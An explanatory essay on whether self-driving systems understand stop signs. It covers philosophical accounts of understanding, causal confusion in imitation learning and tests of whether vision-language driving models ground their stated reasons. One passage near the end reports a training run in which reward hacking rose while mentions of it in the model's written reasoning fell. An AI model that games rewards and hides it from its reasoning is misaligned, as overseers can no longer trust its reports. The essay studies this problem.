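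A person can have the correct explanation of something without understanding it. A learner driver might memorise for a theory test that stop signs keep vehicles on crossing paths from colliding, yet be able only to repeat the sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a common intuition that understanding demands more intellectual sophistication than knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what the learner is missing.

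### Abilities, what-if questions and conscious grasp

Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016) describes understanding why something is so as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why drivers have to stop at a junction can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can infer the rule from the reason (crossing traffic won't stop for her) and the reason from the rule. She can also make both inferences in similar cases that nobody has explained to her. For example, if the traffic lights at a busy junction go dark, she can work out that she should stop there too, which a learner who has only memorised the explanation can't do.

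James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a good explanation lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Applied to understanding, this suggests a simpler requirement than Hills's. Someone who understands why crashes are rare at a junction can say roughly how common they would be without the sign, with twice the traffic or with the hedge cut back. A system could answer such questions through its predictions or actions, without words, so the requirement is easier to apply to a car than Hills's abilities are, since several of those involve explanations.

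Other philosophers think that understanding something requires grasping it consciously. Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2001 that people can know something without knowing that they know it, but can't understand something without understanding that they do. David Bourget argued in 2017 that grasping a claim depends on conscious experience. His example is a person who has never seen colour and believes that ripe tomatoes are red without fully grasping that claim.

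In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argues against Zagzebski that understanding is not transparent to the person who has it. An experiment by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil supports this. In 2002 they asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and people lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked. A feeling of understanding is poor evidence of understanding. Bourget could accept that and still hold that grasp requires experience, but then we would have to decide whether a car is conscious before we could say whether it understands a stop sign.

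A sign classifier comes closest to understanding on the account of Strevens (2024), who argues that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. By this standard, a good classifier largely grasps what it is to be a stop sign. But Strevens is describing what it takes to grasp the properties in an explanation. Understanding why drivers stop also requires having the correct explanation, and the classifier has none.

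### Freeborn's systematic understanding

Freeborn designed his account so that it could apply to machines. An agent, which may be a person, a computer program or an organisation, has systematic understanding of some property of a target if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target and doesn't merely store examples.
2. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target. In a car these include the processing that turns light into pixel values and the fixed list that pairs each output with a type of sign.
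3. The agent can use the model to make reliable predictions about the property.

The agent has to make these predictions itself. If researchers use a probe to extract information that a network carries but never uses, their success doesn't count as the network's understanding. The links do belong to the agent, so Freeborn usually credits understanding to the whole program in use and not to the trained network alone. Supporters of the systems reply to the Chinese Room similarly credit understanding to the whole system.

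Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. An agent has more of it if its model is more compact and if its predictions stay accurate under a wider range of changes that shouldn't matter, such as new lighting or a new background. Freeborn's example is the orbit of Mars. Tycho Brahe could use his tables of observations to predict the planet's position a short time ahead. Johannes Kepler could derive the same positions from an ellipse, and Isaac Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of gravity.

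One of Freeborn's cases involves Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could recover the contents of each square from the network's activations, with an error rate as low as about 2%. Similar probes failed on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations to encode a different board. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

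Freeborn concludes that the network understands the state of the board. The network also passes a kind of what-if test, since its predictions change correctly when one square changes from black to white and everything else stays the same.

Freeborn thinks most networks do less well. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that their understanding is real but consists of a patchwork of rules that each work for some inputs. Once the loss is low, training puts little pressure on the network to replace several partial rules with a general one. A small change in the input can then move it from a region where the network is reliable into one where it isn't. Language models, for example, have often added small numbers correctly and made more mistakes as the numbers grew. He adds that much human understanding is patchy too. For example, a physicist who can catch a ball on Earth would probably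 miss it on the Moon.

A fractured understanding can be hard to distinguish from no understanding. Freeborn says a network that relies on a shortcut has picked up noise, but the junction shortcut tracks a real regularity on some roads. Whether it meets his first condition depends on where people intend to use the network.

A larger gap is that a model can predict very well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed something. Freeborn mentions causal understanding as a possible extension of his account but doesn't develop it.

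### Signs, crashes and Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first, association, is about what seeing one thing indicates about another. The second, intervention, is about what would happen if someone changed something from outside. The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different.

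Suppose a county has 100 dangerous junctions and 100 quiet ones, with stop signs at 80 of the dangerous junctions and 20 of the quiet ones. A sign halves the yearly risk of a crash at either type of junction.

| Type of junction | Sign | Number of junctions | Yearly crash risk | Expected number with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Dangerous | No | 20 | 20% | 4 |
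| Quiet | Yes | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Quiet | No | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |

At the level of association, the 100 junctions with signs have a crash risk of 8.2%, compared with 5.6% for the 100 without. In Pearl's notation, P(crash | sign) = 8.2%. A network trained to predict crashes from a list of which junctions have signs would correctly learn that a sign indicates a higher risk.

Pearl writes do(sign) for the intervention of putting up a sign regardless of what the junction is like. If the county put signs everywhere, half the junctions would have a risk of 10% and the other half 1%, so P(crash | do(sign)) = 5.5%. If it removed all the signs, the risks would be 20% and 2%, an average of 11%. Signs are associated with more crashes only because the county puts them where crashes are likely. An official who relied on the network's correct predictions and removed the signs would increase the number of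 crashes.

This calculation assumes that the type of junction affects where signs go and that signs don't affect the type. Nothing in the table shows this. Suppose the first column recorded whether a junction has long or short queues, and that the signs cause the long queues. With the same numbers, putting signs everywhere would create long queues at 80% of junctions, and the crash risk would be 8.2% instead of 5.5%. To know which figure is right, the county needs to know how signs and junctions affect each other, or to put up signs at random and see what happens. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that even complete knowledge of the associations almost never settles every question about interventions.

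Suppose a dangerous junction without a stop sign had a crash last year, and we want to know whether a sign would have prevented it. Of every 100 such junctions, 20 have a crash in a year without a sign and 10 would have one with a sign. If signs only prevent crashes, those 10 are among the 20, and the chance that a sign would have prevented this crash is 50%. But signs might also cause some crashes, for instance when a driver brakes and the one behind doesn't. In the extreme case, signs would prevent all 20 original crashes and cause 10 others, and the chance would be 100%. That chance depends on how individual crashes happen, and even a perfect experiment with signs couldn't distinguish these cases, because the average risk is the same in both.

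Drivers use all three levels at a stop sign. They expect crossing traffic because they see the sign, they judge whether a van would have to brake if they pulled out now, and after a near miss they may realise that it wouldn't have happened if they had waited.

### Imitating the wrong cause

A network that learns to drive by imitation learns only associations between recorded scenes and what human drivers did in them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the second's doesn't. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well but drives badly, because it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

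Training would favour this rule because it predicts nearly every frame correctly. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second and the driver brakes for 3 seconds in every 30. The rule "brake if the light was on in the previous frame" is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends, so it is right in 298 of 300 frames, or 99.3%. A network that brakes for the right reasons, but starts and finishes half a second later than the driver, gets ten frames wrong and scores 96.7%. Yet a car following the rule would never start braking, because the light comes on only once the car brakes.

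As with other shortcuts, testing on new recordings doesn't reveal the problem. The correlation breaks only when the network starts driving and its own actions control the light, so the network itself causes the distribution shift.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simulated control tasks and three video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the video games, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting an expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang's group in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path as well as the current scene had a lower error on recorded driving than one that received only the scene (0.83 compared with 0.99). When it drove in the game, it covered about half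 the distance the other network did and had almost twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

Their remedy uses interventions. They trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets and kept the inputs that led to the best results. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. They tested it only in simple artificial settings, and it worked worse when each input mixed several factors, as raw pixels do.

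Later researchers found several versions of the problem. In the "inertia problem", a driving network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, because in most recorded frames of a stationary car the driver is still waiting. This could be a particular problem at a stop sign, which looks the same when it is time to go. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses networks that receive recent observations and learn to repeat their last action. Its method assumes in advance that the previous action is the misleading information, so it needs no trial runs but isn't a general solution. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify misleading inputs by varying the state in which a system starts. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method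 never discards a real cause, but they applied it only to balancing a pole and moving a simple robot arm.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper from November 2026, reports that each version of the problem has needed its own fix and that no fix has been shown to work on another version. It calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". More data doesn't always help, because copying an input can be the exact solution to the imitation task. The one general remedy is for an expert to correct the network in situations its own actions have led to, which is expensive. Some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and blame the feedback between a network's actions and its later inputs. Under either explanation, a low error on recorded driving is weak evidence that a network brakes for the right reasons.

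The reinforcement learning that often follows imitation should help, because the network is then trained on the results of its own actions. A simulated car that brakes only after its own brake light comes on will soon crash and receive a low reward.

### When doing well requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem that seems more encouraging. An agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They measure decisions by regret, the difference between an agent's average score and the best it could have got. If the regret is zero under every change, researchers can reconstruct the exact causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Small regret still lets them reconstruct an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion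 to the regret. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that controlling an outcome despite disturbances requires accounting for its causes, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

The proof finds when an agent changes its decision. Suppose a car can see a stop sign but not the crossing road. Leaving the law aside, stopping loses 1 point, and driving on loses 10 points if something is coming and none otherwise. Where the county has put signs, something is coming 40% of the time. Researchers leave the crossing road alone in a fraction q of trials, keep it empty in the rest, and give the car these proportions. Driving on then loses 10 × 0.4 × q points on average, so the best decision changes from driving on to stopping when q reaches 25%. Researchers who didn't know the 40% figure could calculate it from the value of q at which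 the car switches.

Next, the researchers put signs at every junction, busy or not, and tell the car about the change. Something is now coming at only 28% of signs, so the car should switch when q reaches about 36%. A car that had learned only that signs go with traffic would still switch at 25%. Between those two values it would stop when it should drive on, with a regret of up to 0.3 points. If the researchers require a regret below 0.3, this car fails, and any car that passes must have learned that putting up a sign doesn't create traffic. If they allow a regret of 0.3, both cars pass and the test can't distinguish them.

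The theorem depends on several assumptions, which driving systems meet to different extents:

1. The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. Driving violates this, because other drivers react when a car pulls out.
2. The best decision depends on what the environment is like. Driving clearly meets this assumption.
3. The agent knows what has changed. Cars usually don't, but Richens and Everitt point out that adapting without this knowledge is harder, so the theorem also covers an agent that manages it.
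4. The agent does well under every "local" change to any variable that affects its score, and under random mixtures of such changes. A local change alters one variable without regard to the others, such as putting a sign at every junction. No driving system has shown this.

Later work has largely removed the first assumption. In *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the original theorem to agents that affect their environment, such as an autonomous car that affects the flow of traffic, though this version requires perfect decisions and a fully known scoring rule. Their longer paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, also applies their results to sequences of decisions made with incomplete information, which is closer to driving. Richens and colleagues turned to more general agents in *General agents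 contain world models* (2025).

The fourth assumption is the main obstacle. Engineers build an automated driving system for specific conditions, and a car that stops for a billboard fails under even a small change. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they haven't proved it.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a robust agent. An agent can't learn which causal model is right if its training data fit more than one, as the crash records did. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that interventions helped simulated agents cope with new situations. But cameras and lidar are correlated, low-level sensors, and the paper concludes that learning robust causal representations from such sensors with few interventions is "practically intractable".

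"Learned" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but so would a huge table listing the right decision for every possible change. Freeborn would call that memorisation. Richens and Everitt's remark that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'" is therefore true only in a limited sense of "understanding".

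The theorem is more useful in reverse. Where it applies, an agent that has missed an important causal relation must do badly under some change. So if engineers suspect that a network brakes because of the brake light, they should be able to find a test that exposes this, such as covering the light.

### Grading three systems

A system's grade under these definitions depends on what it is supposed to understand. Recognising which signs are stop signs is different from understanding why a driver has to stop and when she can go. The table shows grades for three systems on both.

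| | Bare sign classifier | Same classifier in a full driving system | End-to-end driving network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills's abilities | None | Some correct conclusions, no explanations | Some correct conclusions, no explanations |
| What-if questions | Only about labels | Some about its own actions | Depends on its training |
| Conscious grasp | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Freeborn's conditions | Met for types of sign | Met for types of sign and some traffic | Possibly met, probably fractured |

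The bare classifier can answer a narrow what-if question. If someone edits the sign out of a photograph, a good classifier no longer outputs "stop", provided it has an option for no sign. The best networks on the German benchmark classified signs that weren't in their training data, so they weren't just storing examples. They meet Freeborn's conditions for understanding which type of sign a picture shows, at least for pictures like those in the benchmark. But a classifier predicts nothing about crossing traffic, so it doesn't understand why drivers stop under any of the definitions.

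Putting the same classifier in a full driving system adds understanding without changing its weights, because the agent now includes the map, the forecasts and the planner. How much it adds depends on how the forecasts work. Some planners predict where everyone else is going and then fit the car's path around them. They use association to predict what a van will do, given what the sensors show. If the forecast also changes with the car's own plan, for example by predicting that the van will brake if the car pulls out, the system answers a question of intervention.

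Engineers may deserve much of the credit for this. In a similar case, Freeborn trained two versions of a network on Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky. The other had Kepler's elliptical orbit built in and had to find only the details. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) as 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn considers it debatable whether that counts as the network's own understanding. The same doubt applies more strongly to a planner with a hand-written rule for stop signs, because the rule doesn't include the reason for it.

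The end-to-end network could rank above or below the modular system, depending on how it was trained. If it learned only by imitation, it may be relying on its own speed or its last action. If it was also trained in a simulator where other cars react realistically, it may have learned what happens when it pulls out too early, but it can't have learned about anything the simulator leaves out.

None of the three needs to answer counterfactual questions to drive. Engineers answer these questions by replaying a recorded incident in simulation with one thing changed. That understanding belongs to the company unless the car's software can use the results.

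The same kind of replay could show where an end-to-end network belongs in the table. With the simulated car waiting at a stop sign, engineers would first change only the crossing traffic, to see whether the car goes when the road clears. They would then keep the road clear and change only the speed reading the network receives. If the car goes when the reading is above zero but stays put when it is zero, the network has learned that a stopped car remains stopped.

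## Driving models that state their reasons

Engineers can find out what a car responded to by replaying an incident with one thing changed, but having the car output its reason would be much quicker. Some driving systems now include a vision-language model that can output "I am stopping because of the stop sign". This sentence gives a ground and a consequence, so it looks like part of the sign's inferential role. But a model trained on enough human writing might produce it simply because people often write similar sentences about junctions.

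A model's explanation can show that it grasps the reason for stopping only if the explanation depends on what the image shows and not just on what is usually true. Researchers call this dependence visual grounding. The reason given must also be the one that makes the car stop. A model can pass a test for one of these requirements and fail a test for the other.

### How the models are built and trained

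A language model generates text one token at a time. It is trained like the sign classifier, except that the correct answer is the next token in existing text and the model chooses among many thousands of tokens instead of 43 signs. To add vision, engineers divide each image into patches and train an encoder to turn each patch into a list of numbers that the model can process like a token.

A vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of connecting the written reasoning to the path. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then special tokens that stand for movements, so it predicts the path partly from its own text. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write one sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk",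 and a second network generates the path from the language model's internal state. ORION's planner receives an internal state reserved for planning, but not the words. OmniDrive's planner doesn't receive the reasoning in any form.

Recordings of driving rarely include the driver's reasons, so someone has to supply them for training. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the camera images, a list of what was in the scene and the path the driver went on to take, and asked it to explain that path. People checked about 5,000 of the 50,000 explanations and had only two redone. These reviewers could check that an explanation fitted the scene, but not that it was the driver's actual reason. If a driver had stopped at the line to let a passenger out, GPT-4.1 would probably have given the stop sign as the reason. A model trained on these explanations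 learns which one usually goes with a scene and a manoeuvre.

Waymo's robotaxis already include a vision-language model, and Nvidia has released Alpamayo for anyone to download. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) included Alpamayo in their tests in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* because it is designed for production cars. Most other models that researchers have tested are small, general-purpose models or research prototypes.

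### Answering without the picture

The simplest test of visual grounding is to remove the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about the traffic, what it will do next and what the car should do. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of image corruption such as fog or a failed camera, and text alone. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93% with the images.

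| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion weights) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The image added almost nothing to the scores of the first four models. The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the frame, and a model can guess a direction of travel from those clues. Similar scores with and without the image don't prove that a model ignored it, since the model could have got different questions right each time.

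The other three models lost between 20 and 37 points, so their answers depended on the images. Two of them scored well below 33% when given black pictures instead. A model that declined to answer would also score that low, and declining is the right response to a black picture.

GPT-4o's written answers about prediction and planning scored about 95% as high without images as with them. Another language model graded the answers and evidently rewarded sensible general advice. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, most models' accuracy fell, and some answered that they couldn't judge from the image. These models could apparently take account of a bad image, but often didn't unless the question mentioned the damage.

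The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, November 2026) reports tests of six open models with 2 to 8 billion weights, using 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. With the images, the models correctly answered 60% to 78% of the questions about weather and 64% to 80% of those about junctions. The researchers then repeated the questions with a blank image. In the failures they examined closely, the models often still recommended an action with confidence, and at other times refused to answer.

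A model can appear to perceive a scene when it is only favoring the cautious answer. For example, a model that recommends stopping everywhere will be right at every stop sign. The smallest model, Moondream, was right on 85% of the junction questions whose answer was "yes" but only 46% of those whose answer was "no". On the weather questions, it scored 80% for night scenes, where the cautious answer is usually correct, and 37% for clear days.

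Gangisetty and colleagues also used image generators to add fog, rain or snow to clear scenes while keeping everything else in place. The models changed 29% of their answers on average, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. The researchers treat a low figure as a sign of weak grounding, but some answers should stay the same, since fog doesn't remove a traffic light. The figure also includes changes for the worse. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, but it got 67% of the original weather questions right, compared with 78% for LLaVA-OneVision, which changed 33% of its answers.

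Two other results are better evidence of whether the models grasp reasons. When a "not" was added to each weather question, reversing the correct answer, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, about as well as guessing or worse. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73%. The five that did poorly still answered consistently when a rewording kept the meaning. Anyone who understands a stop sign knows that having to stop rules out driving on, and most of these models would be unreliable at that inference.

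At junctions, all six models recognised objects such as traffic lights and pedestrians well, with 78% to 87% correct. On questions about hazards, five of them scored between 34% and 57%. The sixth, InternVL3, scored 81%, which shows that a model with 8 billion weights can judge hazards nearly as well as it recognises objects.

### Knowing when the picture is not enough

A driver whose view is blocked by a van usually knows that she can't see the crossing traffic. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests whether models can likewise recognize when they lack the evidence to answer a question. Each question has two versions, one with all the frames needed for an answer and one that lacks something essential, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving. A model succeeds if it answers the first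 version correctly and declines to answer the second.

Gemma-4-12B, the best of five models, answered 67% of the complete versions correctly but succeeded on only 44% of the pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 17%. On questions about motion, it was right 83% of the time when it had the necessary frames but succeeded on just 1% of the pairs, because it almost always answered even when the frames couldn't show motion. At a stop sign, that would mean judging from a single picture whether an approaching car was slowing down.

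Fine-tuning on thousands of such pairs largely fixed this. Both models then succeeded on about 82% of pairs, and Gemma answered fewer than 1% of the incomplete versions. The improvement didn't depend on being able to find the evidence. Qwen reached 83% after a first round of training that taught it only when to answer, although it could mark all the relevant objects in the images for only 43% of questions. Adding training on where the evidence was raised the 43% to 72% but left its success on the pairs almost unchanged. Qwen could therefore have learned to recognise the kinds of question and image it should decline, which is useful but doesn't amount to knowing what is missing.

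Mammen and colleagues studied models' confidence by adding glare, fog, motion blur or lens smears to driving images and testing five models with up to 10 billion weights. On questions from French driving theory tests, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because many can be answered from general knowledge of driving. On questions about objects in the scene, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 30%, so the model had been using the images. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 50 to 63 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare, so its confidence did not fall with its accuracy.

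Manalu and colleagues obtained the most favourable result on visual grounding, with driving models. They took scenes in which a model's reasoning cited a particular object, such as a stopped truck, used an image editor to remove the object along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. In more than 400 cases across AutoVLA and two versions of Alpamayo, the new reasoning never treated the missing object as present. If the models had cited these objects merely out of habit, they would still have cited some of the missing objects after the edit.

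### Changing the reason and watching the path

If the stated reason produces the manoeuvre, changing the reason should change the path. Song and colleagues first tried leaving the reason out. They trained versions of a model with different inputs and outputs, then used a simulator to score each version's planned paths over the next three seconds out of 100.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion data and written reasoning | 92.4 |
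| Images and motion data, no reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion data only | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, no motion data | 79.2 |

The motion data consisted of the car's speed, its recent path and a navigation instruction, given as text. A model given only this data planned as well as one that could also use the cameras and write out its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the decision in the first version's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, it still scored 92.2. These models seem to have continued whatever the car was already doing, like the imitating networks that learned that a stopped car stays stopped.

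The test makes that strategy look better than it is. Speed and direction mostly determine what a car will do in the next three seconds, and a gentle stop from 30 mph takes longer than that. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car. A harder test might have shown some benefit from the reasoning.

Manalu and colleagues left each model unchanged and edited its reasoning before the model generated the path. They deleted the text, had another program replace the decision with a different one, or used a template to negate the decision. Any edit might disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images. The table gives the average distance the path moved, in metres.

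| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes. Removing the reasoning changed AutoVLA's path much more than altering its meaning did, and replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length also had a large effect. The model apparently needs some reasoning to be present, but the content of that reasoning matters much less.

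Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. When the sentence stated a false decision, the model's planned path moved by more than half a metre, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the sentence had no more effect than rewording it, so the model plans much the same path without it. Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture but lacks the later model's reinforcement learning, and its path responded less consistently to changes of meaning. The reinforcement learning may have given the words more influence in Alpamayo-1.5.

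A small shift in the path isn't necessarily a fault. The edited text contradicted the camera images, and a planner that relies on the images is safer than one that follows a false sentence. A driver who hears "the road is clear" while watching a pedestrian step out should brake anyway. But if the images determine the path regardless of the text, the stated reason isn't what makes the car stop.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no effect when they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasoning, but they tested only one scene. Their main test compared 13 models on 7,285 questions about what was influencing the car. At a green light, for example, the light affects what the car does now, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could soon affect it, and a parked van does neither. Models that answered these questions well were not noticeably better at planning paths, with a correlation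 of −0.1 between accuracy and path error. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

### Accurate reports that cause nothing

A model's stated reason can be accurate even if stating it has no effect on how the car drives. A driver who brakes for a stop sign and explains why a minute later gives the true reason, although the explanation came too late to cause the braking. Similarly, one internal state might produce both a model's path and the sentence explaining it. Editing the sentence would then leave the path unchanged, but the original sentence would still be a good guide to what the car was doing.

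If that idea is right, the unedited sentence and path should agree. Manalu and colleagues checked this for sentences that stated a move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset and 66 of 74 in another. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly below chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

These figures slightly understate how well the Alpamayo models' words match their paths, because the words often describe small adjustments within a lane. A car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up to the right. But on average, paths after "left" should still end further left than paths after "right", and for Alpamayo-1.5 the median endpoints were only a centimetre apart. Alpamayo-1.5's path therefore responded most to edited words, yet its own words predicted its path least. AutoVLA's words usually matched its path,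 although their content had little influence on it.

Agreement between a model's words and its behaviour can also weaken during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training pressure reached the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the tasks, rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

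If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. The number it did mention fell from 89 to about 80, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the share of hacks the model mentioned stayed about the same throughout.

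Engineers could make the same mistake with a driving model. If they reward explanations that mention the stop sign, the model will learn to mention it, whether or not the sign affects the car's path. Engineers couldn't tell from the explanations alone whether it does.

### Larger models and cars in service

The accuracy figures for small open models are weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform. Even among small models, results vary enormously with training, as the fine-tuning on missing evidence showed. Training for driving can also reduce accuracy. In the tests by Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of the questions about causes correctly, while the general model that shares its language component scored 71%. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, because the researchers counted unparseable answers as wrong. Another driving model, OpenREAD, lost only two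 points.

Commercial models aren't necessarily better grounded either. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, but its score on DriveBench's questions about movement didn't depend on having the images. Song and colleagues also gave it a false reading that showed the car drifting sideways at a tenth of its speed. It still described the scene correctly, but its planned path ended 2.55 metres from where the original had.

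Some evidence comes from a more recent frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chembu and colleagues had it draw a diagram for each of 3,189 scenes, showing which objects were influencing the car. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal status, most often because the model had treated something irrelevant as a cause. The 46% rate is high for a strong model given labelled images and a map, but each diagram covers many objects, and one mistake was enough for a diagram to count as corrected. The researchers say their prompts may have caused some of the errors.

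Production cars are harder to assess. Waymo's use of a vision-language model to interpret officers' hand signals is the most favourable case for understanding, since no list could cover every gesture. But Waymo's design description includes no success rate, and none of these studies tested the company's model. Its cars also sometimes send questions to remote workers, as one did in Austin about a school bus's signals. A correct response to an officer might therefore come from the model, another component or a person.

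The testing method does carry over from the small models. Road workers often control traffic with a paddle that reads STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. Engineers could show a production model the same scene with the paddle at STOP, at SLOW, and edited out, and record the explanation and planned speed each time. They would then keep the paddle at STOP and delete or reverse the explanation. If the explanation changed with the paddle in the first test but the planned speed didn't, the explanation would be well grounded in the scene, but the speed would depend on something else.

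## What a good driving record supports, and what trust adds

Passengers can't run tests like these on the car that picks them up, but they can know how far cars like it have driven and how often they have crashed. A good record can justify getting in even if nobody knows what the software understands about stop signs. How much the record justifies depends on where the cars drove and on whether the passenger means to rely on the car or to trust it.

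### Relying on a car and trusting it

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), describing trust as reliance on another person's good will. Her example was Kant's neighbours, who relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he didn't keep his habits for their sake. Karen Jones, in "Trustworthiness" (2012), put more weight on responsiveness. On her account, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her to do something as a reason to do it.

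Mark Ryan's "In AI We Trust" (2020) concludes that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them, because the systems have no feelings towards anyone and can't bear responsibility. C. Thi Nguyen's "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude" (2022) describes trust differently, as no longer questioning whether something will do its job. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and a passenger who reads a book through every junction trusts the car.

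These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a rope can merit Nguyen's kind of trust without having good will. But people who have stopped questioning a system may not notice when conditions change. This matters little for a passenger in the back of a robotaxi, who couldn't brake anyway, but more with driver assistance, where a person must catch the software's errors. At least one Tesla driver has been too confident in Autopilot to do so.

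Here, reliance means counting on the car to perform, and trust also includes expecting it to respond to one's reasons or interests.

### A reliable process that nobody understands

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the standard statement in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). On this view, nobody has to know why the process works. People had justified beliefs about what was in front of them long before anyone understood how eyes work. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. They argued that researchers can be justified in believing the results if, for example, the method has worked in the past and its results stay about the same when the assumptions change.

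If the car's software is reliable, a passenger can be justified in believing that the car will stop at the sign, even though neither the engineers nor the software can explain how it recognises signs.

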